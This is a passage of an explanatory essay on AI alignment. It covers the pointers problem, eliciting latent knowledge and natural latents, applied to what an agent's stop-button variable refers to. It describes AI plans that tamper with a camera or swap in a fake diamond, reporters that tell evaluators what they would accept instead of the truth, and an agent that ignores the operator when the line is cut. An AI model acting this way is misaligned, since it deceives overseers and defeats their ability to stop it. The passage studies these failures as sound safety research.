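The designers' idea of a press is also part of a model, the one in their heads. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables, which people infer but don't observe directly. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, and not just want to believe it, even though they will never find out.

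An AI that learns from people's judgements can miss this difference. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

The AI can't always aim for the real thing a person cares about, because there may not be one. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that variable. The AI can then plan with the person's model, which predicts badly, or with its own model, in which the person's values may be undefined. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

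Wentworth thinks that some variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien could discover that examining one tree gives information about others. A stop button is like a tree in this respect, but the uncaused press that do(pressed) seems to describe may be more like a ghost, which corresponds to nothing.

Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied that researchers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching models from outside. People already have experience of losing a concept they cared about, and the AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases. Demski adds that a person can reasonably object to an AI that uses their goals but its own beliefs. If the AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese, they won't trust its plans even if it has their goals exactly right. For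 a stop button, this would mean asking the operators what should count as a press after the line is cut. That is sensible while they can answer, but the agent has to understand the question and report the relevant facts.

### Asking the agent what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to get such reports. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor seems to have information about the tampering, since it forecasts the resulting video correctly.

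"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a predictor that models what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. It adds a reporter, a second component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. The reporter is meant to be a direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to a human concept. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond. The worry is that training will instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the training data contain only cases that people judge correctly, the two kinds of reporter give the same answers.

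A reporter for the stop button has the same ambiguity. If it was trained with a clear camera and an intact line, its answer to "is the button pressed?" could describe the state of the cap or predict what an operator watching a monitor would say. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to penalise reporters that simulate the operator, and find a way each could fail.

| What the penalty falls on | Why it might favour the translator | How it can fail |
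|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is big enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Computing time | A simulator has to reason from the video afresh | The reasoning that training requires may be easy |
| Using late steps of the forecast | The theft happens before any clue to it appears on camera | If a robber first rigs the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
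| Working with many predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

They also suggest comparing answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could have spotted it is probably a simulator. They present this as a promising direction, not a solution.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the difficulty. Suppose an evaluator gives correct feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. If the training procedure does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every agent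 that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator would accept.

The theorem shows that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely. Nor does it rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. It assumes that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that every question refers to exactly one of them, which excludes the split in "pressed". Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

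### When two models must share a variable

In some cases one can prove that a variable will reappear in another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. They consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

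- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from any moderately large part of the gas. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one part from the details of a distant part.

Suppose that Bob's latent variables also meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of computing Λ from Bob's variables, whatever they are, exactly when Λ is natural. This is because Bob's variables must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ if Λ is redundant. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural, each determines the other.

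For the stop button, X₁ could be a camera's view of the cap and X₂ the signal on the line. Real observations contain errors, so the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. With two observations, the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know Bob's variables is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

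In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second set of results leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

In the earlier example, the button goes down with probability 0.099, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The signal arrives with probability 0.99 if the button is down and 0.001 if it is up, so observing the signal leaves about 0.019 bits. If the camera is equally accurate and its errors are independent, Bob's variables must leave no more than about 0.037 bits of uncertainty about whether the button is down. An agent that learns a new model of these observations will therefore almost certainly still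 have something that corresponds to "pressed".

Now suppose that the line is always cut. The signal then carries no information about the button, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, and the limit rises to 0.93 bits. That limit is more than the original uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, where the possible meanings of "pressed" no longer coincide.

The errors are averages, so they can also hide a rare fault. Suppose the cap and the voltage disagree only one time in 10,000, when someone pushes the cap while the line is cut. Knowing the voltage then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the cap. By this measure the two variables are nearly the same, but an agent that follows the voltage will ignore the operator in the cases where the difference matters.

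Later work concerns a looser kind of natural latent, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. The observations don't have to determine its value, but once we know one observation, the other must tell us nothing more about the latent. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a temperature that determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. We can't work out the exact temperature from either one, but if both change at about the same temperature, we can tell from either whether the temperature is above or below that point. That coarser variable is a natural latent in the strict sense.

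Wentworth and Lorell thought in 2025 that they had proved that such a coarser variable always exists, with errors not much larger, but one step was invalid. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of AI models and checked by computer. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and others have since reduced this bound to 96. Tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. An error of 0.001 bits could grow to nearly 0.1 bits with a factor of 96 but would stay negligible with a factor of 2.

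An agent can't learn from a natural latent, even a perfect one, which variable the word "pressed" names. Wentworth and Lorell say people who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which latents.

### What structure leaves open

All these methods assume some connection to the world. De Blanc keeps the agent's sensors and motors fixed, and Alice and Bob already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued around 1980 that a theory's structure alone can't supply such connections.

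The argument swaps what terms refer to. For example, "the red button" could refer to the maintenance button on the agent's casing, and "the maintenance button" to the red button in the control room. If we also reinterpret "down" so that it applies to each button exactly when the other one is down, "The red button is down" is still true in the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other term in the same way, every sentence of the theory keeps its truth value, so we can't tell from the theory which interpretation is right.

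De Blanc's method has a limited version of this problem, because it requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the two buttons play identical roles in the new model, swapping them gives a translation with the same score. A sensor that responds to only one of them would break the tie, but that leaves open what fixes the meaning of the sensor's variable.

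We could try to fix what a variable refers to by adding a sentence to the theory, such as "'pressed' refers to whatever causes the signal". Putnam replied that this is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret "causes" as well. The philosopher Michael Devitt answered that the causal connection itself fixes reference, not a sentence about it. A cable runs from the red button to the agent regardless of what the agent's model contains. This is a good answer about what the variable refers to, but the agent plans with its model, so the designers still have to make the model respond to that connection.

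Saul Kripke and Putnam himself had helped to develop a causal-history account of reference for names and natural kinds. On this account, a variable refers to whatever produced the examples from which the agent learned it. An agent that learned "pressed" from one button would still mean that button after being moved to an identical room. Designers who rely on this need a record of what physically happened in training. They also need examples that separate the possible causes, since every ordinary press moved the cap, closed the contact, raised the voltage and set the flag. If they replace a worn-out button, they have to teach the agent that the new one counts.

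Researchers who test whether an agent has learned to keep a variable tied to the same thing as its model changes have to state beforehand which acts count as setting that variable. Otherwise, as Jørgensen and colleagues showed, the agent can explain away any failed prediction.

Other philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, think that a representation refers to what it has the function of tracking. This view handles a replaced button more easily, because a new button that does the same job is still the stop button. It also explains how a variable can be wrong. If the variable's function is to track the cap, "not pressed" is an error when the line is cut. But it can be unclear which function a representation has. A frog's brain state that leads it to snap at flies could have the function of tracking flies, food or small dark moving things, and a learned variable can be just as ambiguous. If training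 rewarded the agent for responding to the flag, the variable's function may be to track the flag, whatever the designers intended. To make it track the cap instead, the designers would have to make success in training depend on the cap in cases where the cap and the flag disagree, and keep checking this as the agent learns.

Designers might instead say that the variable's function comes from their purpose, which is to let operators stop the agent when they want to. Its function is then to carry the operator's decision. That would settle the case of the cut line, since the operator has decided to stop the agent even though no signal arrives. But do(pressed) sets the variable without any decision by the operator, so it removes the connection that, on this account, makes the variable stand for a press.
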